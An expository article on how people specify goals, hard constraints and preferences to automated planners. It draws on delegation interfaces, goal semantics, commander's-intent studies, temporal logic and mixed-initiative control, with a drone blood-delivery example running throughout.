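# How People and Automated Planners Share Goals, Constraints and Priorities

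## What the person must tell the planner before it plans

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing courses of action. An automated planner takes a description of a situation and of what someone wants done, and proposes what to do. Planners route vehicles, assign aircraft to airport gates and draw up missions for unmanned vehicles, and people now also ask chatbots based on large language models to plan their holidays. In every case, someone must first tell the planner what to achieve, what it may never do, how long it has, and which outcomes matter more than others. This information, the facts of the situation and the available actions make up the problem definition.

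Textbooks use a simplified version. *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning* defines a planning problem as a triple (Σ, s₀, S_g). Σ is the domain, which consists of the possible states of the world, the possible actions, and a function γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s and is undefined if a is impossible in s. The starting state is s₀, and S_g is the set of states that count as success. A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. It solves the problem if the actions are possible in that order from s₀ and the last one leads to a state in S_g. Actions can also have a cost, in money, time or anything else, which defaults to 1. If nobody sets any costs, a planner that looks for the plan with the lowest total cost will therefore look for the one with the fewest steps.

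The person making the request rarely writes all of this. An engineer usually describes the domain in advance, for use in many problems, and the user adds the starting state and goal for each one. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) proposed an extension of PDDL, the standard language of the international planning competitions, that lets constraints go in either the domain or the problem file. Standing rules that apply to every plan, such as laws and operating procedures, can go in the domain, while the problem file holds constraints specific to that problem.

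### One delivery, four routes

Suppose a dispatcher asks for a drone to take blood to a clinic by 10:00 without flying over the school. She also asks that the flight time and the number of people under the route both be kept low. There are four routes to the clinic.

| Route | Flight time | People overflown | Crosses the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 minutes | 900 | no |
| Q | 30 minutes | 300 | no |
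| R | 40 minutes | 100 | no |
| S | 15 minutes | 350 | yes |

The goal is for the blood to be at the clinic. A goal is a state of the world that the person wants brought about. By itself, it doesn't specify how to achieve that state, so any of the four routes to the clinic would satisfy it.

The ban on flying over the school is a hard constraint, a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. It excludes S, even though S is faster than P and passes over fewer people, which makes S better on everything the table measures. A plan that meets every hard constraint is feasible, and a problem that has no such plan is infeasible.

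"By 10:00" is a time limit on the goal. Whether it rules out any of the routes depends on when the drone takes off, which the dispatcher has not mentioned. Someone has to supply the takeoff time as part of the situation, since flight times alone do not determine when the drone arrives.

The rest of the request is about priorities. Flight time and people overflown are attributes, which are measurable features of a plan that someone cares about. Among the permitted routes, each faster route passes over more people, so "keep both low" is not enough to choose a route. The dispatcher still has to specify how important a shorter flight is relative to flying over fewer people, because the planner cannot determine this by searching through routes.

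If she had only meant that she would rather the drone kept away from the school, that would be a preference, a condition that makes a plan better when met but does not rule the plan out when broken. S would then be a candidate again. Gerevini and Long, who also call a preference a soft constraint, define it as something the user would like satisfied but accepts may fail, because satisfying it would take too many resources or conflict with something else. In their planning language, whoever writes the problem has to label each preference as one, whereas "avoid the school" in English could mean either a preference or a strict requirement.

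To choose among feasible plans, a planner also needs an objective function, which combines each plan's attributes into one number to maximise. The dispatcher may never see this function. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, point out that in most route planning and task allocation, designers choose the function's variables and their weights beforehand. If the designers of the drone's planner had included only flight time, it would choose P over Q and R, regardless of how important the dispatcher considered the 900 people.

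### Five ways to delegate

Christopher Miller, who worked on the control of unmanned military vehicles, started from how people delegate to each other. He reasoned that they have done so for millennia and have developed good methods. A supervisor who delegates sets the agenda, broadly or in detail, and leaves the subordinate some authority over how to carry it out. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* distinguishes five things a supervisor can hand over and attaches a duty to each. The drone instructions in the table below are examples added to his scheme.

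| The person gives | For the drone | The planner's duty |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | "Blood at the clinic" | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot |
| A plan | "Fly route Q" | Follow it if possible, whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot |
| Things to avoid | "Not over the school" | Avoid them if possible, report if not |
| Things to include | "Stop at the depot for a cool box" | Achieve or perform them if possible, report if not |
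| A policy | "Fewer people overflown is worth this much, a shorter flight that much" | Work towards the most value under the policy |

A planner given a goal acts differently from one given a plan when something goes wrong. If fog closes route Q, a planner that has only the goal can switch to R, but one ordered to fly Q has to report back. Even if a headwind on Q means the blood will arrive too late to be of use, the order still stands, because under Miller's scheme the subordinate follows a plan regardless of outcome. The person who gives a plan is therefore responsible for making sure that it serves the goal.

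The duty to report makes the first four methods safe to use, but "avoid if possible, report if not" doesn't specify what the planner should do after reporting. A strict hard constraint does, so if every route crossed the school, the drone would stay on the ground until the dispatcher changed the request.

Miller lists no duty to report when the instruction is a policy. He does not explain why, but it is probably because a policy only ranks outcomes, so some available plan always ranks highest, even when all of them are bad. A dispatcher who gives only a policy may therefore never hear that her request has gone badly. Miller meant policies for supervisors who have no single end state in mind, or who must give orders well in advance for circumstances they cannot foresee. In his example, military commanders decide beforehand how much each kind of communication request is worth, and an automated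 manager allocates the network's bandwidth accordingly.

Miller treats the five as parts that can be combined, and the dispatcher's request already combines three: a goal, a thing to avoid and the beginnings of a policy. His table has no separate row for time, so the deadline would have to be part of the goal, as in "blood at the clinic before 10:00".

### The Playbook and its shared language

According to Miller, delegation also needs a language for giving instructions. It should be easy to use and adapt to the time available and the situation, and it should let both sides refer directly to tasks, goals and constraints. Most importantly, the supervisor and the subordinate must share it. The journal article *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* specifies that both sides must share a hierarchical model of the tasks.

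Miller's group built such a model into the Playbook, an interface named after the book of set moves that a sports team learns. A coach can call a complicated move with one word because all the players know what the word covers. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) applies this idea to unmanned combat aircraft. The model divides "ground attack" into flying in, which must begin with take-off, attacking the target, and flying out, with suppression of the enemy's defences as an optional extra. The user and the planner both work from this hierarchy, so "ground attack" covers the same range of behaviour for both.

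In the prototype, the user first picks one of three mission types, such as "airfield denial", and then must give a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, mostly by clicking on a map. Five selections can be enough for a complete plan. The user can then press "Finish Plan" and leave everything else to the planner, or go further down the hierarchy and decide, for instance, whether the aircraft fly in as a formation or dispersed. The planner checks feasibility throughout and can grey out options that earlier choices have made impossible. If the user has chosen targets too far away for the aircraft's fuel, the planner reports the problem.

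Miller and colleagues give two limits on how much the person should specify. Some decisions, such as the choice of target, stay with the person even where the software could make them. At the other extreme, a commander could in principle specify a flap setting of 3.17 degrees at a given hundredth of a second, but the plan would be out of date long before the pilots took off. Similarly, the dispatcher should decide whether the school is off limits, but she should not set the drone's rotor speeds.

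A shared language also limits what the person can express. The Playbook's model contained tasks but no explicit goals, so a user could order an airfield-denial mission but could not state that an airfield should be out of action by the end of the day. According to Miller, earlier prototypes had implemented only two of the five methods, plans and things to include. He expected that adding goals and prohibitions would require fairly small changes. Without those changes, a dispatcher using this interface could have ordered a delivery via the depot but could not have prohibited one via the school.

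A language model lets the dispatcher type whatever she likes, but the system still has to turn her request into a plan. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. The language model can write the plan directly from her text, or it can act as a formalizer, writing the problem in PDDL so that a conventional solver can search for the plan. Only the second way leaves a written problem definition that someone could compare with the request.

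Language models translate informal goals into a planner's formal language fairly reliably where researchers have measured this. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best reached 96%. Some failures came from ambiguous language and others from the limits of the domain description. The test covered one narrow field that already had a formal vocabulary. Even the best model's error rate, one request in 25, would be high for a service that delivers blood, particularly if the wrong plans looked as sensible as the right ones.

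Miller says that the Playbook systems in his paper are proofs of concept, spread over separate projects, and that his group had not yet been able to test them rigorously with human operators. His five methods are an analysis of how delegation works, and the paper offers no experimental evidence for them. Studies with people followed. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues used RoboFlag, a game in which one person supervises several robots, and found that a flexible delegation-type interface improved system performance (*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, 2005). Clare and colleagues accept that the Playbook approach worked in an experimental setting, but suspect that it is too limiting for real command and control because operators choose from ready-made plays and cannot tell the planner directly what they want.

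### Why the work is divided

The person has to tell the planner things because neither can do the whole job alone. Planners are faster than people at path planning and task allocation, and can be more accurate, when there are many variables and little time. Clare and colleagues also call them "brittle", because they account only for the quantities their designers chose in advance. In the simulation the researchers used, the operator could accept, reject or change the schedules that the planner proposed for several vehicles. Only the operator identified targets and approved weapon launches.

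Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens (2005), in *A Framework for Designing and Evaluating Mixed-Initiative Optimization Systems*, divide the work in much the same way. The solver handles the enormous number of combinations, and the user, often a professional in the field, knows constraints and preferences that nobody put into the model. In their account, a feature may be missing because it is so specialised that the modellers remember it only when they see a "solution" that violates it, because the modelling language cannot express it, or because it has too many variants to be worth writing down. They suggest that every field of application may have such features. The dispatcher might know that there is a street market under route Q this morning, which the population figures do not show.

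The division is not perfectly clean. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which a person and a software agent agree on a plan before the agent acts. Its reasons for involving people include their prior knowledge and the fact that, in some fields, they may be better planners than the agent.

A more awkward assumption is that people know what they want before planning starts. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine travel agents for *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* and found that many requirements appeared only along the way. "Sometimes I don't know what I am trying to ask", one traveller said. Some requirements came from the destination, as when a traveller moved her dates to catch the whale-watching season. Others came from the travellers' own tastes, or from the half-finished plan, because a booked flight fixes the time and place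 of much that follows. One traveller, who had told an AI tool only that he was interested in museums, objected when it scheduled four museum visits in three days. The sample is small, and the travellers spent only about half an hour with each of two tools from 2024. The study is therefore weak evidence about what current systems can do, but its evidence about people should stay relevant for longer.

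## Stating the goal

The dispatcher could state a goal, "blood at the clinic", or an action, "fly to the clinic". On an ordinary morning, both lead to the same flight. When the situation is not what she assumed, they lead to different results, as Miller's goals and plans do.

If nobody has loaded the blood, a drone ordered to fly to the clinic can arrive empty and still fulfil the order. A planner whose goal is "blood at the clinic" cannot count that flight as a success, because the blood is still at the depot. If a colleague took the blood over by van last night, the goal already holds and the right plan contains no actions, but the order to fly still sends a drone across town.

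Procedures written in advance often stop fitting the situation. *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) cites a field study of technicians working with an expert system, in which the correct solution departed from the prepared procedure in 78% of cases. It also cites research on nuclear power plants which found that some operators kept following a procedure after circumstances had changed, while others improvised without knowing enough to do it well. The dispatcher risks the first error if she states an action and the second if she states only a goal.

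The second danger comes from how planners represent goals. A goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end, and any final state that contains those facts counts as success, whatever else is true in it. Blood on the clinic's roof satisfies "blood at the clinic", and so does blood that has spoiled on the way. The dispatcher can add facts to the list, such as "at the front desk" and "still cold", but only those that occur to her. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024) point out in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* that a designer can also add facts that record what happened along the way. For example, "the drone has crossed the school" would become true in mid-flight and remain true at the end.

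### What a goal implies about preferences

Someone who states a goal does not necessarily prefer every outcome that meets it to every outcome that does not. Wellman and Doyle (1991) argue this in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* using a standard AI planning example, a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good the bananas are and whether it slipped on a peel. Many of these outcomes are worse for the monkey than many outcomes without bananas. Likewise, the dispatcher would rather the blood stay at the depot than reach the clinic after the drone has hit a pedestrian.

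Their own account compares only outcomes that are otherwise equal. Describe each outcome by whether it meets the goal, written γ, and by everything else the person cares about, written b. Then γ is a goal if, for every b for which both outcomes are possible,

(γ, b) ≽ (¬γ, b)

where ≽ means "is at least as good as" and ¬γ means that the goal is not met. With the rest held fixed, in other words, she never prefers missing the goal to meeting it. Wellman and Doyle speak of a strict goal if she also positively prefers meeting it for at least one b.

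Some things that sound like goals fail this test. In Wellman and Doyle's example, a person prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain but not otherwise, so neither "I am wearing a raincoat" nor its opposite is a goal. The person could restrict the goal to rainy days or state the deeper aim, "I am dry". The dispatcher has the same choice with a cool box. She wants one in July, but in January it is only extra weight, and a planner that treats "blood in a cool box" as a standing goal will include one all winter. She could instead state the deeper aim, "blood still cold on arrival", which applies in both months.

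The planner's vocabulary also matters. Wellman and Doyle prove that when a preference reverses with circumstances, as with the raincoat, either wearing the coat or not wearing it can be a strict goal, depending on how the outcomes are described. Someone who builds a planner with a fixed list of features may therefore determine, without noticing, which goals its users can truthfully state.

The definition also explains why "fly to the clinic" is a flawed goal. It states one part of what the dispatcher wants as if that part were valuable by itself. Planners often break a goal into parts and pursue each separately, but Wellman and Doyle show that a combination can be a goal even when its parts are not. The dispatcher wants the drone at the clinic with the blood on board. If the drone isn't carrying the blood, she has no use for it at the clinic and may well prefer it back at the depot.

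### When two goals compete

Now suppose that a care home also needs insulin, and that the drone has enough battery for only one delivery. The dispatcher has told the planner her two goals and nothing else. By Wellman and Doyle's definition, a set of goals implies that one outcome is at least as good as another if it meets every goal that the other meets and the two are otherwise the same. Delivering both is therefore at least as good as delivering one, and delivering one is at least as good as delivering neither. But the goals don't rank blood alone against insulin alone. The planner still has to choose, and if it looks for the shortest flight, it may choose the insulin because the care home is nearer.

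The condition that everything else be the same is strict. Route P brings the blood to the clinic but passes over 900 people, while a drone that stays at the depot passes over nobody. Because these outcomes differ in more than the goal, the goal alone does not even establish that the dispatcher prefers the delivery. She surely does, but only because she knows how badly the clinic needs the blood, which she has not told the planner.

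A conventional planner makes the delivery anyway because it treats the goal as compulsory. Wellman and Doyle note that adopting a goal involves both a desire and some commitment to pursue it, and they deliberately analyse only the desire. The commitment is useful, but it can make the planner use more resources than success is worth. It also gives the planner no guidance when success is impossible. If a pass-or-fail goal includes a deadline, the planner treats delivering blood five minutes late as no better than never sending it.

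Wellman and Doyle think that repairing this by giving each goal a fixed number of points attributes far more to people than they ordinarily mean by a goal, though they accept that it is consistent with their definition. The insulin, for instance, would have to be worth the same 50 points whether or not the blood arrives. Besides the goals themselves, the planner needs information about the relative strength of competing goals and how they interact. Wellman and Doyle would still keep goals, because a goal narrows the search and gives the planner a simple test for when to stop. They thought calculating with a full utility function would take far more computation.

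### How often subordinates recover a commander's intent

People who delegate to other people face the same difficulty. The US Army's formal remedy is for commanders to attach a statement of intent to their orders, so that subordinates can still serve the purpose of the operation when something unforeseen happens. Shattuck and Woods tested how well this works.

Four battalion commanders and their staffs wrote orders, including statements of intent, for a simulated operation and passed them to their company commanders, four per battalion. The company commanders wrote their own orders and briefed them back to the battalion commander. Shattuck and Woods then devised two surprises for each battalion. In one, the unit could not complete its mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, it succeeded unexpectedly and had to decide what to do next. They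 report that the statement of intent contained enough information to deal with both. Each battalion commander described the response he expected. The company commanders thought aloud on video about what they would do, and the battalion commanders watched the recordings and judged whether the responses matched their intent.

The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 decisions (53%). The researchers then excluded six of these. In three, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the right response by luck. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from the battalion commander's own, but he had accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". This left 11 of 32, or 34%, the figure in the chapter's abstract.

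The 34% is a strict count because it excludes decisions that differed from the commander's own but still satisfied him, and he may be the best judge of whether they serve his intent. Removing only the lucky matches gives 14 of 32, or 44%. On any of these counts, trained officers missed their superior's intent about half the time or more.

Company commanders who matched the intent referred to the written statement and to the procedures in the order. Those who failed to match it generally did not mention the statement. Some had faulty tactical knowledge, some would not act without more information, and some kept to their assigned mission while nearby events endangered the whole operation.

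Shattuck and Woods hoped that favourable results could apply to other settings where a remote supervisor works through people on the spot, but they tested only soldiers. Their study is good evidence that a written purpose, shared training and a briefing back do not guarantee a shared goal, but it gives no error rate for machines. Software can consult the stated goal at every step, which many of these officers failed to do, but it may lack the background that lets an officer make sense of a short order. The sample was small, and the surprises were designed to make the plan fail. There was no comparison group without a statement of intent, so we cannot tell from the study how much the statements helped.

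### Wrong beliefs about the planner

A person can state a goal carefully and still get it wrong because she is mistaken about what the planner can do. Suppose the dispatcher's old drone could deliver only by landing on the clinic's pad. Her new one can also drop parcels by parachute, which is quicker, but nobody has told her. She asks for "blood at the clinic" and sees no reason to mention the pad.

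Sikes and colleagues offer a way to measure the resulting surprise. They represent a state as the set of facts that are true in it. The divergence between two states is the set of facts that are true in one and not in the other. *Goal state divergence* applies this to two final states: the one the person expects, given her plan and her beliefs about the robot, and the one the robot's own plan actually produces. For the drone, the calculation might run as follows:

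- Expected: {blood at the clinic, blood on the pad}
- Actual: {blood at the clinic, blood on the roof, parachute open}
- Divergence: {blood on the pad, blood on the roof, parachute open}

The stated goal is true in both the final state the person expects and the one the plan produces, so the planner has no sign that anything is wrong. In the researchers' example, a person asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps. She expects it to use a watering pail and does not know that it can use a hose. The robot sprays water over the lamps, which shatter and set the greenhouse on fire. The size of the divergence is the number of facts that differ between the two states. It measures surprise rather than harm, since a fire and a misplaced pail would each add one fact to the count.

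A robot rarely knows which plan the person has in mind. Sikes and colleagues therefore calculate the largest and smallest possible divergence between a plan she could expect and a plan the robot could follow. If the largest is zero, the robot cannot surprise her. They then search for the cheapest set of changes to the surroundings that brings both numbers under chosen limits. Moving the hose further away would not satisfy a strict limit, because some plan would still involve fetching it, so the hose must be removed. The method requires a model of the person's beliefs, which the researchers assume is available. They tested its computing time on standard planning problems, without human users.

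In *Goal Alignment* (2023), Mechergui and Sreedharan leave the surroundings unchanged and have the robot work out the unstated part of the goal, a problem they call *human-aware goal alignment*. The person has a true goal G\*, which is a set of facts, but states only part of it, Gᴴ. The stated goal is misaligned if the robot could act in a way that achieves Gᴴ but not all of G\*. The person also supplies a plan that would achieve G\* if her beliefs about the robot were correct. The robot has to find its own plan to achieve G\* while asking her as few questions as possible.

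In one worked example, a user asks a household robot for tea. Her plan is to fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good tea leaves and make the tea. She doesn't know that the robot cannot climb ladders. If it ignored her plan, it would use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

According to Mechergui and Sreedharan, asking "is that all you want?" would not help, because a user's omissions come from her beliefs rather than simple forgetfulness. She would never specify that tea needs water, since she cannot imagine making it any other way. But she could answer a question about a particular fact, such as whether she would mind tea made without water.

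To find the right questions, the robot first simulates her plan under her beliefs. The simulated final state contains tea, good leaves and a used ladder, and the true goal must lie somewhere within it. If the robot could achieve everything in that state, it would do so and ask nothing. Here it cannot, so it estimates for each fact f how likely f is to belong to the true goal:

p(f) ∝ exp(−β · |C(her plan) − C(best plan for Gᴴ and f)|)

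C is the number of actions in a plan, the best plan is the shortest one under her beliefs, and β sets how efficiently the robot expects her to plan. Fetching a ladder is unnecessary if she only wants tea, but it makes sense if she wants good leaves or wants the ladder used for its own sake, so the robot gives both facts a high probability. It then ranks its questions by combining these probabilities with how far each answer would settle whether it can meet the goal. The question about the ladder would settle this completely, because the robot cannot satisfy her if she cares about the ladder, and can achieve everything else without asking more if she does not. However, the algorithm orders its questions only approximately, and over ten runs it asked an average of 4.2 questions, with a maximum of eight.

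The algorithm needed no questions on 13 of 25 problems from planning competitions. In the worst case it asked an average of 29 out of a possible 55, which is more than most people would put up with. The users were simulated. The researchers deleted a fact from each goal and randomly altered the action descriptions to create the false beliefs. They also assumed that the robot knows what those beliefs are and that the answers are always correct. A dispatcher who does not know about the parachute cannot tell the planner about that gap, so in practice the hard part may be finding out what she believes. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gives language models a similar task, in which they see a person's plan and an incomplete list of goals and must name the missing ones.

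### Recovering goals from ordinary prose

Most people will describe what they want in a paragraph. In *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a person's aims a reader can recover from such a paragraph. They used the board game Risk, in which players place troops on a map and fight for territory.

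In the study, 230 participants produced 1,053 examples. For each one, they placed 14 troops on a map, rated six fixed goals from −100 to 100, chose up to eight constraints and wrote a description of their strategy, which averaged about 100 words. One goal was to maximise battles, where 100 meant fighting as often as possible and −100 as rarely as possible. A typical constraint was "I must have troops on Red", where Red is a continent. The researchers trained a small language model of 125 million parameters to recover the goals and constraints from the text and the troop positions. For each goal, the model predicted which of five bands on the scale contained the participant's rating.

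They compared it on 30 unseen examples with 114 human interpreters and with the 2023 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5. The interpreters received a tutorial and a worked example, and ChatGPT received the same information in a long prompt.

| Interpreter | Goals correct, out of 6 | Constraints correct, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| Human interpreters | 1.87 | 4.28 |
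| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The trained model beat both rivals by statistically significant margins but got fewer than half of the goals right. Picking one of five bands at random would get 1.2 of the six right on average, so the human interpreters did only somewhat better than chance. Tambwekar and colleagues suspect that the rating scale is partly responsible, because one player may give a 60 where another would give a 90. If so, some of the errors come from the answer key, and neither the model nor the human interpreters could have avoided them. Scores were higher for the constraints, which were yes-or-no questions, but the paper counts a correctly predicted empty slot as a correct answer, which may inflate those scores.

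The comparison was also uneven, because the model had learned from about a thousand examples, while the interpreters were new to the task and spent about 21 minutes on it. The test was easier than real life in one respect, since players wrote their descriptions after filling in the goals and constraints and may have repeated the wording. The ChatGPT score is weak evidence about current systems. The finding that should last is that readers can misjudge how much the writer cares about each aim, even when they have a full paragraph, the map and the troop positions.

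### Whether language models ask

More recent models do better at some forms of this task. *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) tested whether models could recognise the intent behind indirect instructions. GPT-4o performed about as well as human participants when its prompt included worked examples of reasoning. It was 70% more accurate with this prompt than with the study's other one, so its ability to infer a goal depended heavily on how the researchers prompted it.

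A planner can also ask the person about the goal. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) simulated a robot that has to infer what a person is trying to do without a list of possible goals. When small language models worked alone, their first guess was right 56% of the time, and they made 13 mistakes per interaction. A system called BALI, which could ask questions, was right 75% to 79% of the time and made three or four mistakes. BALI also differs from the plain models in other ways, so the questions do not account for the whole improvement, but BALI did better with them than without them.

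Models often don't ask for missing information even when they can. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks that lacked essential information, along with a tool for asking the user questions. Across 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *AM-Bench* (2026), which removes the goal, context or constraints in 48 tasks or makes them vague, found that the same change to the software surrounding a model can help one model succeed and make another fail more often.

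When GPT-5.2 did ask, its first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came halfway. Asking this late is a further problem when a planner acts in the physical world, because a drone would already be in the air when it asked the dispatcher where to leave the blood.

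## Hard constraints and flexible preferences

"Blood at the clinic" describes the end of the flight, while the dispatcher's ban on flying over the school applies to everything before that. The ban is a hard constraint, which rules out plans before the planner compares any of them. Her wish for a short flight is a preference, which only helps to rank the plans that remain.

With hard constraints, the planner works in two stages. If Π is the set of plans that achieve the goal, it first forms the feasible set

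F = {π ∈ Π : π meets every hard constraint}

and then looks for the best plan in F. For the dispatcher's four routes, F is {P, Q, R}.

A preference instead adds a penalty, λ, to the cost of any plan that breaks it. The planner minimises

cost(π) + the sum of λ(p) over every preference p that π breaks

Suppose the dispatcher prefers to avoid the school but doesn't forbid flying over it. The planner chooses the route with the fewest penalty points, counting only one point for each minute of flight and λ points for crossing the school. Route S scores 15 + λ and route P scores 20, so the planner will send the drone over the school whenever λ is less than 5. Even a ban written as a 1,000-point penalty would allow the crossing if avoiding the school added more than 1,000 minutes to the flight.

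Hard constraints can also reduce the number of routes the planner has to consider. If avoiding the airspace over the school is a hard constraint, the planner can discard a partial route as soon as it enters that airspace, along with every way of continuing it. If avoiding the school is only a preference, the planner has to keep the route, because a fast finish might still make up for the penalty.

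### Rules about the whole flight

An ordinary goal lists facts about the final state, so it is an awkward way to forbid something earlier in the plan. Researchers often instead use linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about a whole sequence of states. Three of its operators cover many everyday rules: G for "always" (from "globally"), F for "eventually" (from "future") and U for "until".

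| The dispatcher's sentence | In temporal logic | True if |
|---|---|---|
| "Never fly over the school" | G ¬school | the drone is not over the school in any state |
| "Stop at the depot at some point" | F depot | the drone is at the depot in at least one state |
| "Keep the hatch shut until you reach the clinic" | shut U clinic | the drone reaches the clinic, and the hatch is shut in every state before that |

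The operators can also be nested. F(depot ∧ F clinic), where ∧ means "and", requires the drone to visit the depot and to visit the clinic at the same time or later.

The formal operators don't always match ordinary English. "Until" in temporal logic requires the second event to happen, so a drone that sits in fog all day with its hatch shut has broken the third rule, though the dispatcher is unlikely to see it that way. "Eventually" has no time limit, so a stop at the depot next week would satisfy the second rule. A person who approves a formula because it contains the right words may therefore approve a rule she didn't mean.

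### Letting the operator steer, within limits

*Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks* (Guo, Andersson and Dimarogonas, 2018) presents a controller that treats hard and soft rules differently while a person helps drive the robot. The operator writes both sets of rules in temporal logic before the robot starts. Guo and colleagues include soft rules because the robot's map is incomplete, so part of its task may turn out to be impossible. If that happens, they want the controller to relax the soft rules and never a safety rule.

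The controller begins by making a plan. It divides the map into regions and keeps track of where the robot is and how far it has got with each rule. Every possible move receives three numbers: the cost of travel, a hard-rule term that is 0 if the move is allowed and infinite if it is not, and a count of how far the move departs from the soft rules. In simplified form, the cost of a plan is

travel + hard-rule term + β × soft-rule departures

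The planner looks for the lowest-cost plan. Breaking a hard rule has infinite cost, which no reduction in travel can offset, so the planner never chooses a plan that breaks one. The weight β determines how long a detour the robot will make to respect the soft rules.

While the robot is moving, the operator can push it off course with a joystick or keyboard. The controller combines the two sources of steering:

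u = u_robot + κ · u_human

Here κ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on d, the distance to the nearest forbidden region. Guo and colleagues choose a safety distance d_s and a buffer ε, and set

κ = ρ(d − d_s) / [ρ(d − d_s) + ρ(ε + d_s − d)]

where ρ(s) is e^(−1/s) for positive s and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the dispatcher could steer her drone this way, with a safety distance of 50 metres from the school and a buffer of 20. At 70 metres or more, κ is 1 and her input counts in full. At 60 metres it counts half, and at 50 metres it no longer counts at all, however hard she pushes the stick. The controller also treats a region as forbidden if entering it would make a hard task impossible to complete, such as a room that the robot could not leave again.

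Guo and colleagues prove that the hard rules hold for every possible human input. The proof assumes that the robot's own steering points away from the forbidden region at the region's edge and that the robot moves as commanded. A drone in a gusty wind would not move exactly as commanded, so the safety distance would have to allow for the deviation.

The soft rules adapt to what the operator does. When she drives the robot along a route of her own, the controller looks for a value of β that would have made her route the cheapest. It repeatedly applies the update

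new β = β − θ · (cβ + v_human − v_planner)

where v_human counts the soft-rule departures on her route, v_planner counts those on the best route under the current β, θ sets the size of the step and c pulls β towards zero. If she breaks the soft rules more than the planner would have, β falls and the robot becomes less strict about them. The calculation of the planner's best route includes a margin, which helps the result apply to new situations.

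In one simulation, a robot carried objects around an office. A hard rule banned one room, and a soft rule discouraged using one corridor. With β, the weight on the soft rule, at 30, the robot took a long route around the corridor. The operator then drove it through the corridor, β fell to 16.35, and the robot made a new plan using the lower weight. When the operator later steered towards the banned room, κ, the weight on the operator's input, approached 0 and the robot continued with its plan.

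The method can learn more than the operator meant to teach. In an experiment with a small real robot, the hard rule was to keep visiting a corridor and one office, and the soft rule was to visit two more offices. The soft rule's weight, β, started at 0, so the robot ignored the extra offices. After the operator drove it to one of them and back, the robot included both in its rounds, because a single weight covered the whole soft rule. The operator may have wanted this, but someone who only wanted to fetch a bag from one office would have made the same trip. The method also doesn't necessarily find the person's true weight, since several weights can make the same route optimal. In a test where the true weight was 15, it found 13.4 on a small problem and 16.5 on a larger one.

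### Users' strategies as preferences

A preference can also express advice about how to solve the problem. Kim, Banks and Shah, in *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users' High-level Strategies*, gave 36 people, mostly students, two problems from the international planning competitions. One involved flying passengers between cities and the other assigning observations to satellites. Participants had 30 minutes per problem to write their strategy and produce a plan by hand. Two experimenters then translated the strategies into the planning language PDDL, which took about three minutes each.

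One participant "tried to have every passenger meet in city2", which the experimenters encoded as a preference that all passengers be in city 2 at some time. Another wanted planes to visit each city at most once, which PDDL can express with a built-in operator. The experimenters could encode 53 of the 72 strategies. The rest were too vague. For example, nothing in the problem definition corresponded to a bottleneck, so they could not encode "pass by any bottlenecks". Of the strategies they did encode, 15 needed new variables, such as a count of how often the satellites' instruments had been calibrated, and 13 changed what the planner had to minimise. A person's advice may therefore require changes to the planner's model as well as added preferences.

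Kim and colleagues wrote strategies as preferences because a bad strategy written as a hard constraint could leave the planner with no solution. They set the penalty for ignoring a strategy at 20% of the problem's estimated cost, though varying it from 1% to 50% made little difference. The planner also correctly rejected impossible strategies that they had invented as a test. They judged plans by the original costs alone, so following the user's advice did not in itself improve a plan's score.

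| Version of the problem | Passengers | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false facts only | 1.7% cheaper (not significant) | 2.5% dearer (not significant) |
| With quantities such as fuel | 13.0% cheaper | 15.9% cheaper |
| With actions that take time | 11.5% cheaper | 9.8% cheaper |

The paper reports an average improvement of 12.6%, which matches the mean of the four statistically significant results. The mean over all six problems is about 8%. In the one case where advice made the result worse, the planner had already found the best possible plan without it, so the strategies could only lead the planner away from that plan.

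Kim and colleagues say that the strategies improved plans without a substantial increase in computing time, but they gave the planner the same 30 minutes with and without advice and took the best plan it had found. Their experiment therefore shows that advice gives better plans in the same time, but not how long the planner needs to reach a plan of a given quality.

Most of what the participants knew may also never have reached the planner. In the passenger problem with fuel, the planner's own plan cost 18,210 and plans with users' strategies cost 15,840 on average, but the plans people made by hand cost only 7,869. The encoded strategies closed less than a quarter of the gap between the planner's own plan and the handmade ones.

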